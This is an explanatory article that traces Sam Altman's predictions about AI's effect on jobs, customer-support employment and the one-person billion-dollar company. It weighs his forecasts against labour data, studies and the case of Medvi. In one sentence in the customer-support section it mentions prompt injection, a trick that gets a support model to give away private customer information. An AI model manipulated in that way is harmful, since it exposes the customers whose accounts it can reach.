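# Sam Altman's predictions about AI, jobs and the economy

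## Employment as a whole: from warnings of lost jobs to the retraction of 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He dropped out of Stanford in 2005 to co-found Loopt, a location-based social network, and was president of Y Combinator, which invests in startups, from 2014 to 2019 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). He helped found OpenAI in 2015. For more than a decade he has publicly predicted how AI will affect work, prices and companies, and employers, investors and politicians have listened to his predictions since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

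OpenAI sells access to its AI models. Individuals subscribe to ChatGPT, businesses pay to build the models into their own software, and programmers use Codex, an AI agent for writing code. (An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps by itself, using software tools.) The more human work these products can do, the more customers and investors might pay, so a forecast that AI will take over office work also implies a large market for OpenAI. But the same forecast can hurt the company, because people who expect to lose their jobs may vote for regulation or fight the data centres that OpenAI needs. Altman therefore has a stake in both kinds of forecast, and in 2026 he moved from frightening forecasts towards reassuring ones.

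### The premise of 2021

Altman explained the reasoning behind his job forecasts in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay published in March 2021. The title refers to the pattern of computer chips doubling in power, at the same price, about every two years. Altman argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of producing almost anything. Once software could think and learn, it would do more of that work, and the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. Goods would get cheaper, but workers would lose bargaining power, and income would shift to the owners of companies, machines and land. Altman wrote that most people would end up worse off if policy didn't change.

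The remedy was a tax on the things that would hold the wealth. A national fund, the American Equity Fund, would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, paid in cash, and would hand the proceeds to every adult. Altman reckoned that within ten years each American adult would receive about $13,500 a year. For 250 million adults that comes to some $3.4 trillion annually, which a 2.5% tax raises only if the companies and land are worth about $135 trillion. Altman got to that sort of total by assuming that both would roughly double in value over the decade. (An encyclopedia article, *Sam Altman*, gives the payment as monthly. That would cost about $40 trillion a year, more than the whole US economy produces.)

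In the essay, Altman gave dates for the technology but not for unemployment. He wrote that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and chatbots were doing both long before March 2026. He predicted that programs would do assembly-line work within ten years.

### The warnings, and what came with them

In a 2023 interview with The Atlantic, quoted in Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, Altman said, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." He complained that many people in the field pretended AI would only ever supplement workers. In January 2025 he wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. By his own later account, this was somewhat early. He did not say that AI had crossed into "major economic utility"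 until March 2026, and he placed the crossing within the previous few months.

Altman's warnings grew more specific in mid-2025. In June he said that entry-level white-collar jobs were at risk. "A lot of jobs will go away," he told his brother Jack on the podcast Uncapped, as Rogelberg recounts in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (2026). In July, at the Federal Reserve, he said that customer support was a category of jobs that would vanish. In August he repeated that some classes of jobs would "totally go away", but he also said that if he were graduating from college then, he would feel like the luckiest kid in history, as Lichtenberg reports in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (2025).

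In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Altman said some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He did not know what share of layoffs this explained, and he said real displacement was happening too. (Displacement here means workers losing jobs, or not being hired, because AI does the work.) He expected the effect to become "palpable" within the next few years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. On 11 March, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock, he returned to the theme of the 2021 essay. He said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance changes if it is hard "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He thought nobody knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital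 balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes him from the previous December, when he predicted a "painful adjustment" over the next few years but said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

Altman nearly always paired the loss of jobs with the arrival of others. On the June 2025 podcast he said that people had always been good at "figuring out new things to do" and that he did not believe they would ever run out. He made the same point in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* and in the February 2026 interview on AI washing. The clearest exception dates from 2014, when he warned of "a new idle class", as Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* points out. So going into 2026, he was forecasting large, fast and painful displacement followed by new work. He said that AI could replace 40% of jobs, according to Stout's *The billion-dollar justification* (2026). That figure does not specify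 how many people would be out of work at once, or for how long.

### What Altman took back

On 26 May 2026 Altman spoke by video at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, in an interview with the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn. *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, quotes him most fully. Altman said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic implications. He had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now", and he was "delighted to be wrong". He did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about. He said he had raised the alarm because he saw a real risk that people should discuss, and added that "it still may" happen.

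Altman retracted only a belief about timing, for one group of jobs. He kept his distance from predictions of catastrophe, which he attributed to competitors. He cited no employment figures and did not withdraw his March remarks about labour and capital. Several outlets reported a broader retraction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that he admitted he was wrong that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, which goes further than his quoted words.

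He said he changed his mind after letting an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with a note that it was "Sam's AI", and then going back to writing some of the replies himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with people, and that many jobs have a human part that AI will not replace. This is thin evidence, because people who write to a chief executive want that person's attention and authority. Few people feel the same about the junior analyst who checked the spreadsheet, and Altman had worried about the junior analyst's job.

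Over the summer he went further. He told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most. He then wrote on X that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had eliminated. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* quotes him as adding, "This is not what I expected." DoNews' *奥尔特曼称AI迄今创造新就业机会* (2026) dates the post to 12 July, Beijing time.

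The claim that AI produces a net gain in jobs is much stronger than the claim that it causes smaller losses than feared, and the evidence for a net gain is weak. The best support in *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026) is a study by the financial-technology company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, which found that the companies investing most in AI had increased employment by roughly 10% more than similar companies that had not adopted it. Comparing more companies would not fix two problems with this study. A company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI, and a company that grows by taking customers from a rival may add jobs while the rival cuts them.

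By August Altman's explanation had changed. On a podcast with David Senra, released on the 23rd, he said that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 came out in 2023 and had underrated the economy's inertia, because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* noted that he did not say which forecasts he meant or how far off the timelines were. He also talked about his inbox again, this time calling his own scrolling and pasting a habit that he kept up although he had a better way to do it.

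The two explanations for the inbox lead to different forecasts. If customers and colleagues want a human being, the jobs are fairly safe, but if they are only slow to change, the jobs will go later. Altman leaned towards the second explanation in his most recent remarks, to Stanford's business school in October 2026. Fore quotes him as saying that "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, will pass entirely to AI, but not as quickly as many expect. This is close to the 2025 forecast, but with a later date.

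### Hiring, layoffs and the next recession

US figures for autumn 2026 support the part of the retraction about timing. In September employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of those on payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November, the lowest on record according to Goldman Sachs. But hiring was also slow, at 5.4 million, or 3.4% of payrolls. Lichtenberg, who collects these figures in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), describes an effect that has shown up in stagnant hiring rather than in layoffs, with workers keeping their jobs while people without one struggle to find work. Low layoffs alone therefore don't show that AI has displaced no one, because displacement also includes people who were not hired.

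Goldman researchers estimated that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year, mostly through weaker hiring of junior workers, and added 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate (MEXC, 2026). The monthly figure is only 0.3% of the 5.4 million hires made each month, but over twelve months it adds up to 192,000 jobs, more than the 181,000 the US economy added in all of 2025 after revisions.

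Counts of "AI layoffs" are a poorer guide, for the reason Altman gave in February. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted nearly 50,000 AI-linked job cuts for 2026 by the time MEXC reported, but that count depends on what employers choose to announce. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, thinks some employers are using AI to cover for thin margins and nervous customers. A study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026 surveyed thousands of executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nearly 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. Even if AI caused all of the nearly 50,000 cuts announced over several months, they would be few compared with the 1.6 million layoffs in September alone.

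Goldman's economists expect "low-hire, low-fire" conditions to last about one more year before displacement begins to have a larger effect. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs in the transition to AI. They base their argument on earlier automation. The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. On this view, the calm labor market of 2026 is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because a healthy economy hides that effect.

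Only a recession can test this theory, so steady employment figures outside one don't count against it. Goldman forecasts growth of 2.4% and no recession for 2027. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a simpler explanation, that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads slowly. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich whose filling shrinks while the bun grows, meaning that workers do less of the core task and more of the checking and supervision around it. Both accounts fit all the autumn figures, but they differ on what will happen to jobs exposed to AI after the next downturn.

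### The young-worker dispute

National totals could hide harm to people starting office careers, the group Altman had singled out. The best-known evidence of this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, and sorted occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, which is not itself a forecast of job losses. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with workers of the same age in less exposed ones, adjusting for changes at each employer. Since late 2022, employment of the young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

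The strength of the design is that it adjusts for employers. If a software company loses its customers and cuts staff across the board, the loss hits exposed and unexposed workers alike and drops out of the comparison. But a shock that hits junior programmers in particular, at many companies at once, does not drop out. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, and the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, which may have caused such a shock. The Decoder cites a study from several universities which found that the slump among programmers and copywriters began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have started it. AI could still have deepened the slump, and the two findings are compatible if the end of low interest rates started it and AI then kept juniors from being rehired.

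The Yale Budget Lab uses the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, to track whether the mix of occupations has shifted unusually fast since ChatGPT's release and whether people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed for longer. Up to March 2026 it had found no significant change in either. Peter McCrory, head of economics at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also reports no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude, Anthropic's model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, stresses that McCrory's own employer had been predicting the opposite.

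These results are good evidence against a broad upheaval but weaker evidence about graduates. A household survey reaches few 22-year-old programmers in any month. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to no occupation and cannot raise the unemployment rate of an exposed one. Payroll records miss that graduate too, but they do show the drop in the number of young people at work. On present evidence, entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has weakened, though it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. That is less than Altman warned of in June 2025, and it gives little support to the July 2026 claim of a net gain.

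### Why the tone changed

Many observers suspect that Altman changed his mind more because of public relations than because of labour statistics. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told TIME that research had shown Americans to be quite negative about AI and that the industry, "in particular Sam Altman", had responded with an about-face. He added that it was hard to say whether the forecasts had changed or only the narrative (Schneid, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*). Gizmodo cites an NBC poll in which only 26% of people viewed AI positively, and a Reuters and Ipsos poll in which more than half worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work.

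Another possible motive is money. Rogelberg, writing in Fortune on the day of the Sydney interview, linked the reversal to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, valuing each company at an estimated $1 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for its sale in June. Noahpinion suspects that competition also played a part, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become the most vocal in predicting mass job losses, which left room for OpenAI to present itself as the friendlier company.

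The wish to raise money could explain Altman's earlier warnings as well as his retraction. Three months before the retraction, Stout, who also runs an AI company, had accused the same chief executives of spreading fear about jobs to justify the billions that investors had given them. If both alarm and reassurance raise money, that motive cannot explain why Altman switched.

The timing of Altman's retraction does little to show why he changed his view. Hostility to AI and the share sale both became pressing in the spring of 2026, as the sceptics point out, but by then the forecast layoffs had also not happened, and people with no AI shares to sell were changing their minds too. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the proportion of chief executives who expected AI to cause significant cuts in headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. A month before the Sydney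 interview, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argued that a highly exposed job can survive because customers want a person or because lower costs raise demand. The share sale was still ahead in October, although Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) that Altman had ruled it out for 2026. That month he was again telling students that AI would take over wide swaths of today's jobs, which he might have left out if he cared only about the share price.

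David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, allows for both explanations. PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports him as saying that technology executives may have noticed the labour market was not imploding, and may also have realised that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. The evidence alone was enough to justify what Altman said in May, but not what he said in July, so salesmanship is harder to rule out as a motive for the July remarks.

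Altman's statements don't give an unemployment rate for any particular date, so readers cannot tell from them whether his private forecast changed. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which readers can check against the unemployment rate in May 2030. Altman said that AI could replace 40% of jobs and that people would find new things to do, which is compatible with unemployment of either 4% or 14%.

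## Customer support: the job category said to be disappearing

Altman hedges less about customer support than about any other occupation. On 22 July 2025 he spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital rules, where Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, interviewed him. When Bowman asked about the labour market, he answered that "no one knows what happens next". Later Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked where the job losses would fall, and Altman said that some areas were "just like totally, totally gone", giving customer support as his example.

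### What Altman claimed and what he forecast

The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) contains Altman's full answer, which combines a claim about the present with a forecast. He claimed that AI had already mastered the work. He said a caller now reached something like "a super smart, capable person", which could do everything any of the company's support staff could do, and "It does not make mistakes." He predicted that people who call customer support are "going to be talking to an AI, and that's fine", but gave no date. He was predicting who will answer the phone, not how many people will have jobs. A company could let AI answer every call and still employ people for the calls it can't finish.

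The claim about mistakes was false as a general description of support bots in July 2025. Altman had told the same audience that AI could not yet manage tasks as long as those people can. He had also warned about prompt injection, in which someone tricks a model into giving away private information, and a support bot with access to customers' accounts is an obvious target. In mid-2026, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, he admitted that he had underestimated "how jagged these models are going to be", meaning very good at some things and poor at others.

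The forecast rests on a different argument, about what customers want. Altman said it didn't bother him at all that the voice on the line was not a real person. He contrasted this with medicine, where he thought ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors but still wanted a human doctor involved. By his account, then, whether a job is safe depends on whether customers mind dealing with an AI, rather than on what AI can do.

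He returned to the subject with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that September, saying he was confident that people doing "a lot of current customer support that happens over a phone or computer" would lose their jobs (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). This is narrower than "totally gone", and he made an exception for support where the customer wants to be sure of dealing with the right person. Roche (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*, took him to be suggesting that programmers could be next, but Altman said he did not know whether there would be more or fewer programmers in five or ten years.

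Roche also collected replies from companies that sell support automation, and most were sceptical. Tod Famous of Crescendo predicted that more people would be working in customer service in three years' time than in 2025. These companies may have a commercial reason to play down the threat to jobs, since they sell to managers of support departments, who may not want to hear that their departments will disappear.

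Altman did not mention customer support in his May 2026 retraction, either in the Reuters report or in CommBank's own account, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he conceded that day that customer support will largely disappear. It credits Reuters, but the Reuters report contains no such remark. He therefore neither withdrew nor repeated the forecast. The retraction is still indirectly relevant to it, because many support jobs are entry-level office jobs, and the lesson he drew from his inbox is hard to reconcile with his indifference to who answers a support line.

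### The count in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service lost more jobs than any of the other 17 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. The 18 occupations together lost only about 20,000 jobs because others, particularly medical secretaries, grew.

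The count ended two months before Altman spoke at the Federal Reserve, so it shows that the decline had already begun when he made his forecast but cannot test the forecast itself. The Bureau took a year to publish it, which makes a count for May 2026 unlikely before the spring of 2027. At a decline of 4.8% a year, the occupation would take about 14 years to halve, which is not close to disappearance.

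The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a much milder decline of 5.5%, or 153,700 jobs, over the whole decade, as AI makes office staff more productive. One year's decline already equals about 85% of that. The projection also counts self-employed people, which the yearly survey may not, but that can hardly explain the gap. Unless the decline slows sharply, more jobs will be lost than the Bureau projects.

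Some of the lost American jobs may have moved abroad rather than been automated. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call-centre workers earn about $2,866 a month on average in the US, against roughly $243 to $1,948 in the Philippines. The US job count falls whether a job moves to Manila or is taken over by a chatbot, so the worldwide total is a better guide to automation.

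### A shrinking world total and a growing Philippines

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely cause, but it doesn't prove that AI is the cause, since anything else that hit call centres in particular would produce the same pattern.

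Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, draws the opposite conclusion from the Philippines, the world's largest call-centre employer. He argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show there first. Instead, call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Slok explains this with the Jevons paradox, the observation, made in 1865, that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. In his view, AI makes each call cheaper, so companies pay for more of them.

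Both sets of figures can be right. Slok's come from the Philippine outsourcing association, whose total of about 1.9 million workers covers the whole industry, including IT and back-office work (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Revelio counts only call-centre jobs, but in every country, and its data run into 2026, while Slok's end in 2025. The fall that Revelio describes began in high-income countries, so the Philippines could have gained some of those countries' work even as call-centre jobs fell worldwide.

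The paradox is harder to accept as the explanation, because Philippine outsourcing had been growing for six years before ChatGPT existed, and cheap labour accounts for that growth without AI. In 2022 the association planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would mean a smaller workforce than today's. Its president, Jack Madrid, named AI adoption as one of the reasons, along with global competition and changes in what clients buy.

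The analyst firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre workers worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. It estimates that the 2029 figure would be 1.9 million higher without automation, so in this forecast automation slows job growth but need not cause layoffs.

### Cuts and rehiring inside companies

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the latest survey of customer service leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Of the 275 leaders surveyed, 21% said their organisations had cut human support staff because of AI, and those organisations had cut 16.7% of the workforce on average over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, the loss would be 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5% of all support staff. That is a little over 2% a year, half the rate at which US support jobs were disappearing before Altman spoke.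 The true figure could be well above or below that, because one very large employer can outweigh dozens of small ones.

The share of organisations making cuts has hardly changed. In an October 2025 survey of 321 leaders, Gartner (2025) found that 20% reported cuts, while 55% reported stable staffing and more customers served. Organisations seem to have used AI mostly to handle extra work.

Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, is the best-known exception. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and Customer Experience Dive reports that he credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations. "I need less heads," he said. Salesforce sells such agents, so it knows how to run them and has a reason to advertise the result. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting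 Jobs, Gartner Finds* reports that the broadcaster Sky cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs in an AI-led restructuring.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, began hiring people again even though its chatbots were handling two-thirds of customer service conversations. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the bots were cheaper but gave "lower quality" output, and he wanted customers to be able to reach a person, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories*. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank, which later hosted Altman's Sydney interview, dropped a plan to replace 45 customer-service staff with a voice bot. The staff's union had disputed the bank's claim that the bot was reducing calls, and the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant.

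Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, describes a "cut fast, rehire later" trap in which managers cut staff because of what they expect AI to do, and the remaining staff can't handle the work it fails to do. Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the latest survey, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier cuts and another 11% planned to. If AI was the reason for all those earlier cuts, a third of the organisations that made them have already rehired, though perhaps only a few people each.

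### Why the job can outlast its tasks

OpenAI has its own explanation of why AI's ability to do a job does not always lead to job losses. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 US occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the work still needs a person, and whether customers will buy more of the service if AI makes it cheaper.

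That last point depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 15%, so the total labour needed is 1.15 × 0.9, or 1.035 times what it was, and employment grows by 3.5%. With an elasticity of 0.8, it is 1.08 × 0.9, or 0.972 times what it was, and employment shrinks by about 3%. Employment stays the same when the elasticity is a little above 1.

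Richmond uses these tests to put 18% of jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term and 24% in a group that will reorganise and may shrink. Another 12% could grow, and 46% should see less immediate change. Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) gives customer service as an example of the higher-risk jobs, but OpenAI's own summary names data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders instead.

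Richmond's report says AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of a customer service representative who works online or by phone, though many customers still prefer to speak to people. Its test of whether a job needs a person leaves out that preference and counts only stricter reasons, such as a licence, hands-on care or physical work. The framework therefore makes customer service look riskier than Richmond's description of customers would suggest. Its measures are also rough, because OpenAI had its model GPT-5.4 judge which jobs need a person and estimate how demand would respond to price, instead of observing real customers.

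Demand for customer support depends mostly on how long a call takes, because callers mostly spend time rather than money. If a call takes one minute instead of an hour on hold, people may call about problems they would once have put up with. The extra calls create work for people only if AI needs help with some of them. If AI can handle calls alone, twice as many calls require no more staff, and the Jevons argument no longer holds. Altman unintentionally gave the Federal Reserve audience an example. An Uber driver had told him that ChatGPT answered the support emails for his small business, which could never have paid anyone to do it. The business could offer more customer support without anyone gaining or losing a job.

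Cost may also protect some jobs. Gartner predicts that by 2030, resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, more than many offshore workers cost today. This prediction is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement at the Federal Reserve that the cost of AI was falling more than tenfold each year, unless the problems left for AI become much harder or its sellers keep most of the savings.

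### The case that larger losses are coming

Forrester is gloomier about the jobs than its rival Gartner. Its report *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* forecasts that 38% of the US jobs lost to generative AI by 2030 will be in office and administrative support, the category that includes customer service. Forrester points out that US job postings in customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above theirs, and that pay has stagnated since May 2025. Its main finding is that companies can now take on more inquiries without adding staff. Even so, it expects many contact centres to fall short of the projected rates of automation, because mistakes would be too costly or the AI lacks the information or access to other systems it needs.

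The better argument for Altman's side is that a support department can shrink without laying anyone off. In Gartner's latest survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving support staff to other parts of the business, while only 20% were using forced reductions. A department that loses a fifth of its people each year and replaces none of them will halve in about three years, and layoff counts won't include those losses. The 3.5% calculated above may also leave out much of this, since a manager may not think of an unfilled vacancy as a cut. Layoffs may rise too. Gartner (2026) found in the spring that 31% of leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by March 2027.

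Klarna's retreat is also weaker evidence than it was, because it reflects the limits of early 2025 chatbots and the models have improved a great deal since. Rehiring at some companies has not stopped the worldwide decline. In Revelio's data, the drops have grown larger, and the most recent quarter's was the steepest yet.

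## The one-person billion-dollar company

If AI can do the work of a support department, it might do that of other departments too, and a founder might never need to hire anyone. In an interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, Altman said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool, in a group chat, on the first year in which there would be a one-person billion-dollar company. It "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen," he said. Later accounts date the remark to 2024, but Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, places the interview at a conference in September, so Altman probably made the remark in 2023.

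Altman named no year, so his prediction cannot be proven wrong. He did expect ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations to come first, and "pretty soon", according to Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024). Dario Amodei of Anthropic did name a year. In May 2025, his colleague Mike Krieger asked him on stage when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear, and he answered 2026, with 70 to 80% confidence.

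The ten-person forecast went only slightly beyond what had already happened. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating site Plenty of Fish was a partial precedent for the one-person company. Markus Frind was its only employee in 2008, when it made $10 million in profit, but it had about 75 employees by the time he sold it for $575 million in 2015. For Altman to be right about a one-person company, AI has to make that kind of hiring unnecessary.

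### What AI takes over, and what it leaves

Companies usually hire because more customers mean more work. Software weakens that link, since a founder can build a product once and sell it many times, but somebody still has to fix bugs, find buyers, answer questions and handle payments. AI agents are supposed to take over these tasks. Ben Broca, who runs a California company with no employees, uses AI tools to handle his email, help write and debug his code, answer customers, sign up subscribers and process refunds, according to ifeng's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

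Other work is harder to hand over to AI. Vasant Dhar of New York University, who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most founders would not let it handle tasks where a mistake could be disastrous, such as analysing a contract with a major client. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, thought that closing a big sale would still take a person. The investor Alex Gurevich expected the first one-person unicorn (a startup valued at $1 billion or more) to be a software company or online shop that sells to consumers, because businesses that buy software want regular service and tighter security. James Currier, also an investor, preferred a team of three because he thought lonely founders make bad decisions.

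Contractors and suppliers do the work that neither the founder nor the AI can do. AI also costs money, so a founder who saves on wages by hiring nobody may still have a bill that grows with every customer. Broca lost money on many customers because Anthropic charged him for each use of its model Claude, and he switched to free Chinese models.

### What would count as success

Altman's remark about ten-person companies refers to valuations, so he probably meant that investors must value the one-person company at $1 billion too. Every considers this test too lax, because Altman could probably raise money at that valuation just by announcing that he had an idea. (In 2025, Altman himself complained about the valuations of three-person startups.) Every instead requires $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which would make the company worth $1 billion at ten times revenue.

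Startups also reach high valuations faster than they used to. *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one in five European startups now reaches $1 billion within two years, presumably counting only those that reach it at all. A tiny company's high valuation may therefore reflect investors' mood as much as what AI can do.

Deciding who counts as part of the company is no easier. Sutera would add a caveat for a founder who used contractors for design and coding, and Every says much the same of software companies that have no full-time employees but rely on cheap part-time developers. A more sensible test is whether people outside the company do the work that its customers pay for. Ruling out all outside help would be unreasonable, since even a lone programmer rents servers.

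### Medvi

The best-known candidate is Medvi, a telehealth company that sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, the class that includes Wegovy. The New York Times profiled it on 2 April 2026. Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi from his house in Los Angeles in two months, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, according to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprint of the profile. He used AI to write the code and website copy, make the pictures and videos for advertisements, handle customer service and analyse how the business was doing. Medvi had 300 customers in its first month and sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year. Gallagher then hired his brother Elliot as his only employee and forecast sales of $1.8 billion for 2026.

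In Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through*, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that Medvi fulfils the forecast. He writes that Altman may have said one person, but "if the two are closely genetically related still I will count this". According to Pixel Envy's *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation*, Altman told the Times he would "like to meet the guy".

A bigger difficulty than the brother is that both of the Times's large figures are for sales, while Altman was talking about valuations. At $401 million of sales, a $1 billion valuation would be about 2.5 times sales. That is far below the ten times revenue in Every's test, but Every had in mind the recurring revenue of software companies, for which an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to supply. Medvi has to pay for a drug, a prescription and a delivery for each order, and for advertisements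 to find customers.

The price a buyer would pay therefore depends on the profit left after those costs. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* puts Medvi's net margin at nearly three times the 5.5% of its larger competitor Hims & Hers. That is a margin of about 16%, or a profit of some $65 million in 2025. A price of $1 billion would be about 15 times that profit. If Medvi kept the same margin on sales of $1.8 billion, it would earn about $290 million, and $1 billion would be only three and a half times profit. So a billion-dollar valuation is plausible if the figures are right and the profit would last.

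Medvi's outsourcing is a more serious objection. Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply its doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance (Buntz, 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*). Medvi also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* calls it a middleman that handles the marketing and the digital experience. Hims & Hers had $2.4 billion in revenue and 2,442 employees, or nearly $1 million per employee, compared with $401 million for Gallagher alone. Much of that gap exists because other companies employ the medical and pharmacy staff who serve Medvi's customers, which has little to do with AI.

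### The advertising and the figures

If partners do the medical work, Medvi's own contribution is finding customers, and reporters found many problems with how it did this. On 3 April Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi in the public ad library of Meta, Facebook's owner. Many ran under the names of doctors who seem not to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of the advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers paid for the customers they bring in, and that Medvi worked to take down such advertisements when it found them.

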